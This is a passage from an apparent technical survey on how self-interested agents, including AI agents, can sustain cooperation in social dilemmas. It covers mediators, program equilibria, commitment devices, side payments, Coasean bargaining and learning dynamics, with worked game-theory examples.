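The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes, and Oechssler says it may be slow. For games in which each player makes a single kind of contribution, he suggests selecting the feasible outcome with the largest total. If the players use the mechanism only once, the default remains an equilibrium. The discussion paper is marked "very preliminary", so the general theorem deserves less confidence than the narrower result for linear public goods games that he and two co-authors published in 2022. Laboratory groups of up to fifteen people have used related versions of the mechanism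 with some success.

### Mediators

In the ten-player game, players could delegate their moves to a mediator that contributes for all ten if everyone delegates and otherwise keeps the delegators' units. Delegating then never leaves a player worse off than keeping its unit.

So far this is the ten-signer contract in another form. But a mediator can also give players different tasks. *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, gives an example in which the owners of n computing jobs choose between two machines. The slow machine delays each job by slightly more than 1, however many jobs use it. The fast one causes no delay unless all n jobs use it, in which case each waits 1. The fast machine is better for every job whatever the others do, so all choose it and the total delay is n. If the owners delegate the choice to a mediator, it can send one job,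 picked at random, to the slow machine, which cuts the total to just over 1. If any owner refuses to delegate, the mediator sends all the other jobs to the fast machine, so the refuser waits at least 1, whereas an owner who delegates can expect to wait about 1/n.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved in 2009 that a mediator can sustain the highest possible total payoff in every symmetric game, even against groups that deviate together. In a symmetric game, the players have the same options and interchangeable positions. The mediator achieves this by randomising among the best outcomes. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they also showed that agents only need to tell the mediator that they agree to join.

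Symmetry matters a good deal. Davis and colleagues find that with two jobs of different sizes, two machines and delays proportional to load, the best plan that both owners accept can be 21% worse than the optimum. With other delay functions, a mediator may not improve the outcome in the worst case. The mediator has no money to compensate an owner who would lose from the efficient plan, so such cases may call for side payments.

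Punishing an agent that refuses to delegate can also hurt the agents that do. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) illustrates this with diners choosing between restaurants with limited capacity. One kind of mediator punishes a diner who won't delegate by sending everyone else to the same restaurant, so many of them go hungry too. A *Pareto mediator* makes only changes that leave no delegating agent worse off.

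This is safer if some agents refuse by mistake, but it allows free-riding again. When nine of the ten players delegate, contributing gives each of the nine 2.7 instead of 1. A Pareto mediator that takes every such improvement will contribute for them, and the refuser gets 3.7. Delegation is then stable with four members, as under the weakest useful contract.

### Programs that read each other

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) replaces the mediator with programs that the players write and a shared computer runs. Each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of a social dilemma, both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise (Oesterheld, 2018, *Robust program equilibrium*). A player who submits anything else meets defection, so neither gains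 by changing its program.

Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, since one extra space in a program's text can turn cooperation into defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that run each other, and so treat opponents that act alike in the same way. If each program always simulated the other, neither would finish. One remedy is for each to cooperate with a small probability ε, and otherwise to do what the other would do against it. The chain of simulations then ends after 1/ε steps on average. If mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1 and exploiting a cooperator 3, a program that always defects earns 1 + 2ε against this one, which is less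 than 2 as long as ε is below one half.

Conditions can also contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids this problem by letting a commitment depend on the other player's commitment device rather than on the action the device selects. In its divorce example, each side can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. Either side can also appear without a lawyer, in which case the other side's lawyer cannot find out beforehand how that side will act. Hiring the flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other option, whatever the other side does.

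They prove that, for any two-player game with finitely many moves, a single set of voluntary commitment devices can support every feasible pair of payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Patient players can reach the same range of payoffs in repeated games, but here one round is enough. The result extends to larger groups if the players who punish a deviator can coordinate.

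The devices can replace an outside referee. Suppose two agents want the same slot on a server. An agent that claims it alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both claim it, each gets 2, and if neither does, both get 0. Agents that randomise independently can average at most 3.125 each. With suitable devices, each submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides who claims the slot. Neither can shift the odds as long as the other's number is random, so each gets 5 on average.

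The players must still choose among this wide range of equilibria, which includes mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a contract takes effect only if buyer and seller both sign it. They expect people to settle on one by talking first. Xiong proposes a fixed procedure of several rounds. In each round, the players announce strategies in turn and then vote on them. A unanimous vote binds everybody, and if every round fails, they play without commitments. With enough rounds, all subgame perfect equilibria are Pareto optimal, provided that whenever one player is indifferent between two outcomes, so are all the others. The ten-player game does not meet this condition, because a player does not care which of the others contribute. In that case, Xiong guarantees only that at least one equilibrium is Pareto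 optimal.

When agents have private information, such as how urgent their own requests are, they may need devices that disclose it conditionally as well as devices that bind their actions. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which efficiency can be achieved with conditional disclosure but not with unconditional disclosure.

### What a device has to know and do

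| Form | What somebody must verify | What the device does | A way to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance contract | That each signature belongs to a different agent, and that signers contribute | Holds pledges, then uses or returns them | Sign under one name and take under another |
| Conditional contributions | What each player contributes | Matches statements and carries out the selected outcome | Contribute as promised, but take more in a way that no statement covers |
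| Mediator | Who has delegated, and for some plans what the others do | Makes the delegating players' moves | Delegate one account and act through a second |
| Programs that read each other | That the program on display is the one that runs | Runs the programs | Change the program after inspection |

An escrow account can carry out a promise to pay, but it cannot make an agent catch fewer fish. When a device cannot perform the promised action itself, somebody has to check afterwards whether the agent kept its word, and the agent needs to have something at stake, such as a deposit it loses if caught. In the ten-player game, a signer gains 0.7 by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs. If checks catch half of all violations, the deposit has to exceed 1.4 to deter this, which is more than the single unit each player starts with.

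Someone with extra accounts can defeat a commitment as easily as a quota, by supplying all four signatures to a contract that needs four different signers. These contracts therefore need the once-only identifiers that Friedman and Resnick recommend for reputation systems.

Programs raise another problem because players may be unable to inspect all the code or stop its owner from changing it later. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that let outsiders verify which code is running. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on these environments that exploit the timing and pattern of memory use.

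### Does the device amount to an authority?

Conditional commitments arguably still need an authority to run or enforce the commitment device, although Oechssler presents them as a way to do without a central one. In Xiong's model, a social planner enforces the protocol, and if agents break their commitments, everybody suffers a penalty worse than any outcome of the game. Davis and colleagues call the mediator an authority, though a weaker one than a dictator. The national laws that Oechssler suggests as commitment devices depend on courts. His mechanism also selects the outcome and withholds the players' original statements, so whoever runs it could favour a participant without being noticed. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether an outsider supplies the devices or the players create their own.

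The usual reply is that a device has power only over agents who agreed to it. An enforcer could tax the tenth player until it contributed, whereas the ten-signer contract can only lapse, which leaves that player with the payoff of 1 it would have had anyway. Consent also separates devices from some arrangements that theorists call mediation. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two parties choose AI models to bargain for them, and a platform bans a pricing tool that one of them would use. The ban raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the payoff of the party that loses the tool from 3.90 to 3.85. That party has no reason to agree, so the platform has to act as an enforcer.

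The reply is weaker when a device makes refusal worse than it would have been without the device. A mediator can do this using only the moves of those who delegated, for instance by filling the restaurant that the refuser chose. The refuser is still free to choose its own move, but it ends up worse off for refusing. The folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues permits such threats, because it guarantees a player only what it can secure against a hostile opponent, which in some games is less than it would get in ordinary play. Judging whether consent was free therefore requires comparing the refuser's payoff with what it would have received without the device. The threshold contracts pass this test, since an outsider never gets less than 1.

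## Theory: side payments between agents

A binding commitment removes an agent's option to defect. A side payment leaves the option open but makes it less attractive. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its victim gets 0. Suppose that a lone defector has to pay its victim an amount t. A player's payoffs are then:

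| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | t |
| Defect | 3 − t | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − t, and against a defector if t > 1. The first condition also simplifies to t > 1, so any payment above 1 makes cooperation *dominant*, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does. A smaller payment doesn't change either player's best choice in this game, although it can shift the tipping share in games that have one. If t is 1.5, both players cooperate and neither pays the other.

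An enforcer could impose this rule. Without an enforcer, the players have to adopt the rule themselves. Both have a reason to, since each gets 2 with it and 1 without it. Whether they succeed depends on how they make and accept promises.

### Bargaining over harm

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that agents who harm each other can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Suppose agent A sends x requests a minute to a shared service and earns 12x − x² from them. The requests slow down agent B, which loses x². Without a bargain, A sends six requests a minute and earns 36, while B loses 36. Their combined payoff is highest at three requests a minute, when A earns 27 and B loses 9.

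If A has the right to send as many requests as it likes, B can pay it to stop at three. A gives up 9 and B gains 27, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. If B has the right to an undisturbed service, A can buy permission to send three requests, again for a price between 9 and 27. A sends three requests in both cases, and who holds the right determines who pays.

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) contrasts this approach with a tax on harm. A central authority that sets such a tax has to know the size of the harm and make agents pay. Under a cap-and-trade system, agents set the price themselves by trading a fixed number of permits, but somebody still has to set the cap and stop agents that have no permit. Nobody holds such rights to an open-access resource to begin with, so Coase's first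 condition fails.

Coase did not specify how the bargaining should proceed. Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, supplies a procedure that he calls a compensation mechanism. Applied to A and B, it has two stages:

1. A and B each announce a price per request, at the same time.
2. A decides how many requests to send. For each one, A pays the price that B announced, and B receives the price that A announced. A also pays a penalty that grows with the gap between the two prices.

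A's own announcement does not affect what it pays per request, so A tries to match B's announcement to avoid the penalty. B uses its announcement to steer A. If both announce 8, A sends two requests. B receives 8 for each, but one more would harm it by only about 5, so B wants more requests and announces a lower price. If both announce 4, A sends four requests. Each additional request then harms B by more than 4, so B announces a higher price. If both announce 6, A sends three requests and neither agent wants to change its announcement. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

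The agents need to know the harm, but whoever runs the mechanism does not need to. The agents can also find the equilibrium by simple learning. If A copies B's last price and B adjusts its own price in small profitable steps, the prices converge on 6.

In that equilibrium A pays 18, which leaves both agents with 9. But A earned 36 when it could send requests freely, so only an enforcer could make it join, unless B already has the right to an undisturbed service. In that case, A gains 9 by taking part.

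Varian's solution for the prisoner's dilemma is simpler and needs no outsider to collect taxes. Each player offers to pay the other a set sum for cooperating. In the game above, cooperating costs a player 1 and is worth 2 to the other, so each offers 1 and both cooperate. The two payments cancel out. The players need only a way to make their offers binding.

### When players promise whatever they like

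In *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) let players promise, before the game starts, any payment for any combination of moves. They found that these promises do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when everyone knows the whole game and contracts cost nothing to write.

*Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) shows why with a harsher prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its victim gets −1. Suppose the players have promised side payments that sustain mutual cooperation. Their payoffs still add up to 4, so at least one player, say player 1, ends with 2 or less.

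Player 1 can do better with different promises. It offers to return anything player 2 has promised to pay it, which cancels player 2's offers. It also promises to pay player 2 1.5 if player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. Player 1 now does better by defecting, whatever player 2 does. Player 2's best reply is to cooperate, which gives it 0.5 instead of the 0 it would get by defecting. Player 1 ends with 2.5, and their total payoff falls from 4 to 3. Since one of the players can always profit in this way, no set of promises that sustains mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

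This trick does not benefit the defector in the milder dilemma at the start of the section, because the victim would need more than 1 to go along, leaving the defector with less than 2. It would benefit the defector if a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3. Unilateral promises are therefore most dangerous when a defector gains enough from exploiting a cooperator to share the proceeds with the victim and still benefit. In Varian's version a player cannot make such an offer, because it owes the bonus regardless of its own action.

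Promises can also destroy a good outcome that players would have reached without them. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with two drivers who approach each other and can swerve or go straight. If only driver 2 goes straight, driver 1 gets 1 and driver 2 gets 2. If only driver 1 goes straight, driver 1 gets 2 and driver 2 gets 0. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if both go straight. The first outcome has the highest total payoff, 3, and is an equilibrium even without promises.

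But driver 1 can promise driver 2 a payment of 20 if driver 1 swerves and driver 2 does not. Going straight is then better for driver 1 whatever driver 2 does, so driver 2 has to swerve. Their total payoff drops to 2, and driver 1 never pays the 20. Monderer and Tennenholtz's interested party used the same kind of promise to improve what agents do, but here one participant uses it against the other.

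Larger groups have an advantage in this model. According to Yamada, Jackson and Wilkie found that with three or more players, every efficient outcome can arise in some equilibrium. He points out that this result assumes nobody refuses a payment and nobody runs out of money.

### Offers that stand or fall together

Yamada changes the rules so that a payment counts only if one player offers it and the other accepts it. This change alone does not preserve cooperation in his prisoner's dilemma, because player 1 can still withdraw its old promise, refuse player 2's payments and offer the 1.5, which player 2 has already agreed to accept.

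Cooperation becomes possible once the promises depend on each other. Each player accepts payments only if everybody has made exactly the expected offers, and all offers lapse unless everybody accepts. A player that changes its offer voids the whole arrangement, and the group then plays an equilibrium of the original game. Yamada proves that the players can then support any efficient outcome, with any division of the total that gives each player at least what it would get in some equilibrium without payments. In the milder dilemma, they could divide the total of 4 in any way that leaves each with at least 1. Two players need only make acceptance depend on the offers, as long as the original game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

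The timing of offers may also help. Yamada (2005), in *Alternate contracts for side payments*, found that two players reach more efficient outcomes, in a certain sense, when they take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

Geffner and colleagues consider a similar fix, in which the players vote after all the promises are made, and a single vote against cancels every promise. They regard this as unrealistic in most settings because it lets players cancel each other's binding contracts. But an escrow account that lapses unless every player signs has much the same effect, so their criticism is weaker where players can use one.

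### Small promises in many rounds

Their own protocol does not allow anybody to cancel a promise. It limits how much a player can promise at a time:

1. Each player promises additional payments for any outcomes it likes. For each outcome, its new promises may total at most a cap δ. It can promise the money to other players or promise to destroy it.
2. The promises become public and binding.
3. The players vote on whether to hold another round of promises. They continue only if all agree.
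4. Otherwise they play the game, with every promise made so far in force.

Promises to destroy money are enough to support cooperation in the milder prisoner's dilemma. With a cap of 0.25 per round, both players promise in each of five rounds to destroy another 0.25 if they are the only defector. After the fifth round, a lone defector keeps 1.75, which is less than the 2 it gets by cooperating. The players then stop making promises and both cooperate. If either player departs from this plan, the other votes to stop and both defect. This threat is credible because mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout. A player who cooperates against a defector still gets 0, and a single round of promises up to 0.25 can't make that better than defecting. The deviator therefore ends with at most 1.

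Promises to other players can also correct a lopsided outcome. In one of their examples, two players choose between A and B. Both get 0 if both choose A, and both get −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. With unrestricted promises, player 1 has to offer only 1 to make both choosing B an equilibrium, because player 2 would then get −2, the same as if it alone chose A. This would leave player 2 worse off than with no deal. If promises are capped at 1 per round, player 1 can raise its offer by 1 in each of six rounds, after which both choose B and get 4 and 3. If player 1 stops early, player 2 ends the promises and both choose A.

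The general theorem covers any finite game that has a *non-degenerate* equilibrium, meaning roughly that after any small change in the payoffs there is still an equilibrium close by that uses the same moves. For any division of the game's highest total payoff that gives every player strictly more than this equilibrium does, there is a cap δ > 0 for which the protocol has a subgame perfect equilibrium where each player gets exactly its share. The number of rounds in the construction grows with the number of players, the number of moves and the size of the payoffs, and is inversely proportional to the cap.

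The condition on the equilibrium matters because players need a fallback that survives any single round. Geffner and colleagues describe a game with a fragile equilibrium in which each player gets 5. One player can eliminate that equilibrium with a tiny promise and force an outcome in which it gets 9 and the other gets 2.

The theorem also shows only that a good equilibrium exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is also an equilibrium for both players to promise nothing, stop at once and defect. According to the paper, players can be expected to avoid such outcomes when all would gain, and could fall back on a default division, such as equal shares, if they cannot agree on one. Learning agents that have never seen the benefit of a fifth round of promises may need more help to reach the good equilibrium.

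Somebody also has to run the protocol. One can think of this role as a mediator that collects the promises, ends the promise stage and enforces the transfers once the outcome is known. If the players have agreed to this role in advance, the mediator only carries out their agreement, but it must still be able to observe the outcome and collect from a player that would rather not pay.

### One offer that everybody must accept

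In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let one agent propose a contract that specifies transfers of reward for each situation and action. The others accept or reject it. If all accept, the contract binds everyone; otherwise they play the original game. Their theorem applies to Markov games, in which the agents' actions also change their surroundings, as fishing changes the fish stock. If all agents can observe everything relevant and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium yields the highest possible total payoff.

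This is a stronger claim than that of Geffner and colleagues, who show that some equilibrium is efficient. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates why the stronger claim holds. Player 2 expects 1 if it rejects the offer, so it accepts any contract that gives it at least 1. Player 1 keeps the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. It proposes that both cooperate, that player 2 pays it 1, and that anyone who defects pays a large fine. Player 1 ends with 3 and player 2 with 1.

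The assumptions do a lot of work:

- The contract can depend on everything that affects payoffs, and the agents cannot break it.
- Reward passes from one agent to another without loss, and agents can afford any fine that the contract needs.
- Agents correctly foresee how they will all play with the contract and without it.
- A rejection is final. If the others could write a new contract without the refuser, the participation problem would return.

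The theorem does not show that learning agents will find the right contract, which is a matter for experiments with them.

### How much income agents must share

The contracts described so far attach payments to particular actions. A cruder contract gives each agent a fixed share of the others' rewards. *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2024) studies how little agents have to share. The paper's measure, the *general self-interest level*, is the largest proportion of its own reward that each agent can keep while the action best for the group remains dominant.

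In the milder prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player keeps a share s of their income and gives the rest to the other. Two cooperators still get 2 each, while a lone defector keeps 3s and receives nothing, so cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if 2 ≥ 3s. Against a defector, a cooperator receives 3(1 − s) and a defector gets 1, so cooperating is at least as good if 3(1 − s) ≥ 1. Both conditions give s ≤ 2/3, so the players have to share at least a third of their income.

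Large groups have to share much more. In the ten-player game with tripled contributions, a player who contributes loses 0.7 and gives each of the nine others 0.3. If everybody keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others, contributing changes a player's final income by

−0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 − s.

Each player can therefore keep no more than 30%. With n players and a pot multiplied by r, the limit is r/n, and no other pattern of shares would let everybody keep more. In the hundred-player game where the pot doubles, agents could keep only 2% of what they earn.

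A fine for withholding a contribution is much lighter. It has to exceed 0.7 in the ten-player game and 0.98 in the hundred-player game, and nobody pays it if everybody contributes. But somebody has to define a violation and identify who committed it. An income-sharing contract needs no such definition, because an agent that harms the others also reduces its own income, but it does need a reliable record of what every agent earns.

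### Where payments fall short

Side payments require agents to have something they can transfer. In a simulation, the program can move reward from one agent to another. An AI assistant whose only aim is to finish its user's task has nothing like this to transfer, unless the user gives it a budget. Yamada examines this problem by capping what a player can promise in each outcome at its own payoff there, or at zero if that payoff is negative. With his interdependent offers, the players can still reach an efficient outcome within these limits if nobody's final payoff is negative and each gets at least what it would in some equilibrium without payments.

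Repeated interaction can reduce the side payments needed. In *Finitely Repeated Games with Small Side Payments*, Matsushima (2002) studies impatient players who meet a limited number of times and are liable for only small sums. He shows that a contract can support efficient play if the pledged asset earns interest, even when outsiders cannot verify what the players did. This result is relevant to the ten-player game, where threats to stop cooperating failed once everybody knew which round was the last. However, Matsushima assumes that the players observe each other perfectly.

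The efficient total can also be divided very unequally. Under the formal contract in the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 gains 2 and player 2 gains nothing. Player 2 might refuse on principle, or because it has learned that refusing leads to better offers. Each player then has a reason to hold out for a larger share, and both defect while they do.

Payments for restraint also reward agents for being able to do harm. In Coase's example, suppose A has the right to send as many requests as it likes and threatens to send twelve if B does not pay. A would earn nothing from twelve requests, while B would lose 144. If A can change its mind, B can ignore the threat, because A earns more by sending six. If A can bind itself to carry out the threat, B would pay up to 135 to have it send three, compared with 27 without the threat. Commitment devices that make promises believable therefore make extortion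 threats believable too. In an open system, newcomers could also join just to be paid for not sending requests.

Finally, contracts can miss some of the ways agents harm each other. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, attribute a theorem about this to Huang and colleagues (2026). By their account, when contracts are incomplete in this way, no mechanism can close the "cooperation gap" between what self-interested agents do in equilibrium and what would be best for the group, but agents that also care about the group's welfare can close it.

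Adding a third move to the milder prisoner's dilemma, pretending to cooperate, shows how such a gap can arise. For example, an agent might keep to its quota of requests but make each request larger. Pretending lowers the player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other's by 0.5, whereas real cooperation lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If the executing device cannot distinguish the two moves, it makes the same payments for both. A player then always gets 0.5 more by pretending than by cooperating, however large the fine for open defection. Both players pretend and get 1 each, the same as if they both defected openly.

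Income sharing would work in this case. If each player kept two thirds of its income, one that pretended while the other cooperated would end with about 1.83 instead of 2. But this works only if the players cannot hide income from each other, and an agent that can disguise its actions may also be able to disguise its earnings.

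## Theory: how learning agents fall into collapse or leave it

The theorem of Tewolde and colleagues that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support cooperation in equilibrium also applies beyond social dilemmas. In any game with finitely many players and moves, if some combination of moves would give every player more than an equilibrium of the game does, adding any one of these mechanisms lets the players get those higher payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round, and the reputation records have to cover what an agent's past partners did, what their partners did, and so on. If the records show only the agent's own past rounds, the proof yields only an ordinary equilibrium.

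The proof uses the same threat in each case. The players follow the better plan, and if anyone departs from it, they all go back to the old equilibrium. With mediators and contracts, the plan also covers which proposals the players make and vote for.

Universal defection also remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so the theorem is not enough to predict whether a population will cooperate. That depends on where the population starts and how its agents learn.

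### Copying whoever earns more

A common model of learning in large populations is *replicator dynamics*, in which strategies that earn more than average spread in proportion to their advantage. This can happen through imitation. From time to time an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent picked at random. If the other earned more, the agent adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. When a share x of the population uses one strategy and the rest use another, x changes at the rate

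x(1 − x)(u₁ − u₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the average payoffs of the two strategies.

Suppose that agents meet in pairs and play the milder prisoner's dilemma (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects) for L rounds on average. A share x of the agents play *tit-for-tat*, which means that they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. The others always defect. A lone defector also has to pay its victim an amount t. An agent's expected payoff from a whole match is then:

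| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Play tit-for-tat | 2L | L − 1 + t |
| Always defect | L + 2 − t | L |

Averaged over all partners, tit-for-tat earns x(L − 1) − (1 − t) more than constant defection. It therefore spreads if x is above

(1 − t)/(L − 1)

and dies out if x is below it. This is the tipping share. With no payment, it is 25% for matches of five rounds and 11% for matches of ten. In a five-round match, 20% is too few: tit-for-tat earns 5.2 and constant defection 5.4, so the population slides into universal defection. With 30%, tit-for-tat earns 5.8 and constant defection 5.6, and cooperation takes over.

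A payment of 0.5 is too small to change anybody's best choice in a single round, but it cuts the tipping share for five-round matches from 25% to 12.5%. Small payments can therefore make a large difference when agents also meet repeatedly. This requires some way to collect the payment from the defector and to keep the defector from leaving after the first round to find a new victim.

The formula leaves out unconditional cooperators, who make a population easier for defectors to invade. Suppose they make up a share y of the agents, and there are no payments. Tit-for-tat then earns more than constant defection only if its share exceeds 1/(L − 1) + y. As long as nobody defects, the two kinds of cooperator earn the same, so chance can shift the balance between them. In five-round matches, a population with 60% tit-for-tat and 40% unconditional cooperators would show perfect cooperation on any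 public tally. But tit-for-tat would need a share above 65% to earn more than defectors, so the first few defectors to arrive would spread, at least initially.

Tewolde and colleagues also applied replicator dynamics to the payoffs of language models, and cooperation rose under the mechanisms they tested this way. But they started from an equal mix of six models, so we can't tell from this result how many cooperative models a population needs at the start.

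### Starting again after a disagreement

Longer plans can shrink the region that leads to defection. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), each agent has a sequence of m moves and repeats the last one for ever. Whenever two partners' moves differ, both go back to the start of their sequences.

For patient agents with the payoffs above, a stable sequence is to defect twice and then cooperate for good. An agent that defects in the third round gets 3 once, but then has to start over. If it keeps doing this, it averages (1 + 1 + 3)/3, or about 1.67 a round, instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. One initial defection would not be quite enough, because a repeat offender would average (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as a cooperator. Russell and colleagues call these opening defections a "hazing period". Like newcomers'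 dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, they make a fresh start unattractive.

The paper proves that the share of starting mixes from which everyone ends up defecting permanently shrinks towards zero as sequences lengthen and agents become more patient. With these payoffs and nearly perfect patience, that share is at most 1/(m − 1) for sequences of m moves, or a quarter for five moves and a tenth for eleven. With three moves, the population ends in cooperation exactly when more agents start with "defect, defect, cooperate" than with "defect, defect, defect".

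A population that has already settled on defection may stay there, because constant defection remains an attractor however long the sequences are. A population that escapes may still end up with a poor result. With seven moves, sixteen sequences that end in cooperation are stable. In simulations, those with long hazing periods had the largest regions of attraction, and the best sequence's region shrank as m grew.

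If a pair restarts by accident with probability ε in each round, even though its moves agreed, the bound on defection's region no longer falls to zero. With these payoffs it levels off at ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% when ε is 0.05, and at ε = 0.5 no cooperative sequence is stable. Even without accidents, the result depends on the model's rule that both partners restart. Real agents would have to follow this rule voluntarily, including the victim of a defection, who might prefer to leave.

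### Populations whose members differ

Imitation requires agents to see what others earn. An agent can also learn by *gradient ascent*, adjusting its own behaviour in small steps in the direction that most increases its payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 such learners in a repeated donation game where help was worth twice what the helper gave up. Each agent adjusted two probabilities from random starting values. *Reciprocity* was its chance of cooperating after its partner had cooperated, and *forgiveness* was its chance of cooperating after its partner had defected.

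The population ended in unconditional defection when all agents learned at the same rate, but close to *generous tit-for-tat* when some learned faster than others and the average rate was unchanged. In the second case, agents nearly always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections, which gave them almost the highest possible payoff.

Let r be a partner's reciprocity minus its forgiveness. One more act of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by c but makes the partner more likely to cooperate by r, which adds br on average. The learner therefore gains from cooperating more only if r exceeds c/b, which is one half here. In a random starting population r averages zero, so agents learn to cooperate less, and everyone's forgiveness soon falls to its minimum. Fast learners lose much of their reciprocity in the process, but some slow learners keep theirs. Once nobody forgives,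 these remaining reciprocators can make it worthwhile for the others to become reciprocal again.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this account by switching the learning rates as soon as forgiveness had run out. Populations that had learned at different rates still reached cooperation after switching to a sufficiently low common rate, and those that had learned at a common rate still ended in defection after switching to different rates. The distribution of reciprocity at the time of the switch largely determined the outcome.

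Varied learning rates also helped populations recover. At generous tit-for-tat, r equals c/b, so partners neither gain nor lose by cooperating less, and a small disturbance can start a decline. In simulations, populations with varied rates recovered from all 500 disturbances, while those with equal rates recovered from none of their 500.

At some ratios of benefit to cost, no spread of learning rates produced cooperation. A population with equal rates also reached a cooperative outcome when small random errors disturbed its learning, so different rates are not essential. Most of this evidence comes from simulation, because the proofs cover only parts of the path. One proof shows that defection remains an attractor, and that the population is certain to end there if reciprocity is low enough when forgiveness runs out.

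Diversity matters for a different reason when agents can change partners. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, study simpler learners, each with a single probability of cooperating whatever its partner does. A partner's cooperation is worth b to an agent, and its own defection is worth c. They compare four rules for what happens to a pair after each round:

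| Rule | When partners stay together | Where learning leads on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | Always | Universal defection |
| Always switch | Never | Universal defection |
| Out-for-tat | Only if both cooperated | More cooperation, if agents differ enough |
| Reverse out-for-tat | Only if both defected | More cooperation, if agents differ enough |

In a match of two rounds, the last two rules make agents more cooperative if

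b × V > 2c,

where V is the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Under out-for-tat, an agent that cooperates in the first round has a chance of keeping its partner, and a partner that stays is likely to be more cooperative than a new one. The expected improvement is V. If all agents have the same probability, V is zero and choosing partners achieves nothing.

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed a quarter, so the formula requires b to be more than eight times c. Russell and colleagues state a weaker requirement, that b be more than four times c. Longer matches relax the condition, because a good partnership then brings benefits for more rounds.

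The simulations used 1,000 agents, with b set to thirty times c. Under the last two rules in the table, the population split into a cooperating cluster and a defecting one. The initial variance was 0.05, slightly below the 0.067 that the formula requires, so chance differences in the agents' experiences presumably added the missing variance. A higher learning rate magnified these differences, and cooperation then emerged even among agents that started out identical.

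Of the two successful rules, only out-for-tat can be followed without an enforcer. Agents can follow it on their own by leaving any partner after a round in which either of them defected. Reverse out-for-tat keeps two defectors together, although each would do better on average with a new partner, so an enforcer would have to stop them from leaving.

### When reputation changes the goal

Some models increase cooperation by changing what agents learn to prefer. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators got 1 each and two defectors got 0 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 1 + b and the cooperator got −b. The agents used *Q-learning*, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward each action will bring and mostly picks the action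 with the highest estimate.

Cooperating raised an agent's reputation and defecting lowered it. The better the reputation of an agent's neighbours, the more its reward depended on their average payoff instead of its own. The population could reach full cooperation for b up to 0.42. At b = 0.47, runs that differed only in their random starting conditions ended in either universal defection or about 80% cooperation.

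An approximation in the paper explains why there are two outcomes. It implies that cooperating raises an agent's reward if the average reputation around it exceeds 4b/(1 + 5b), on a scale from 0 to 1. If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors have 0, two cooperating neighbours are enough to make an agent cooperate at b = 0.3, but three are needed at b = 0.47. Small clusters of cooperators are fragile when three are needed, and whether one of them survives long enough to grow can determine which outcome the whole grid reaches.

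Reputation works here by changing the agents' goals, so a mechanism designer cannot use it as a rule. An agent in a reputable neighbourhood is rewarded partly for how well its neighbours do. The owner of a selfish agent would have no reason to install such a reward, and publishing the same reputations would not create that reward.

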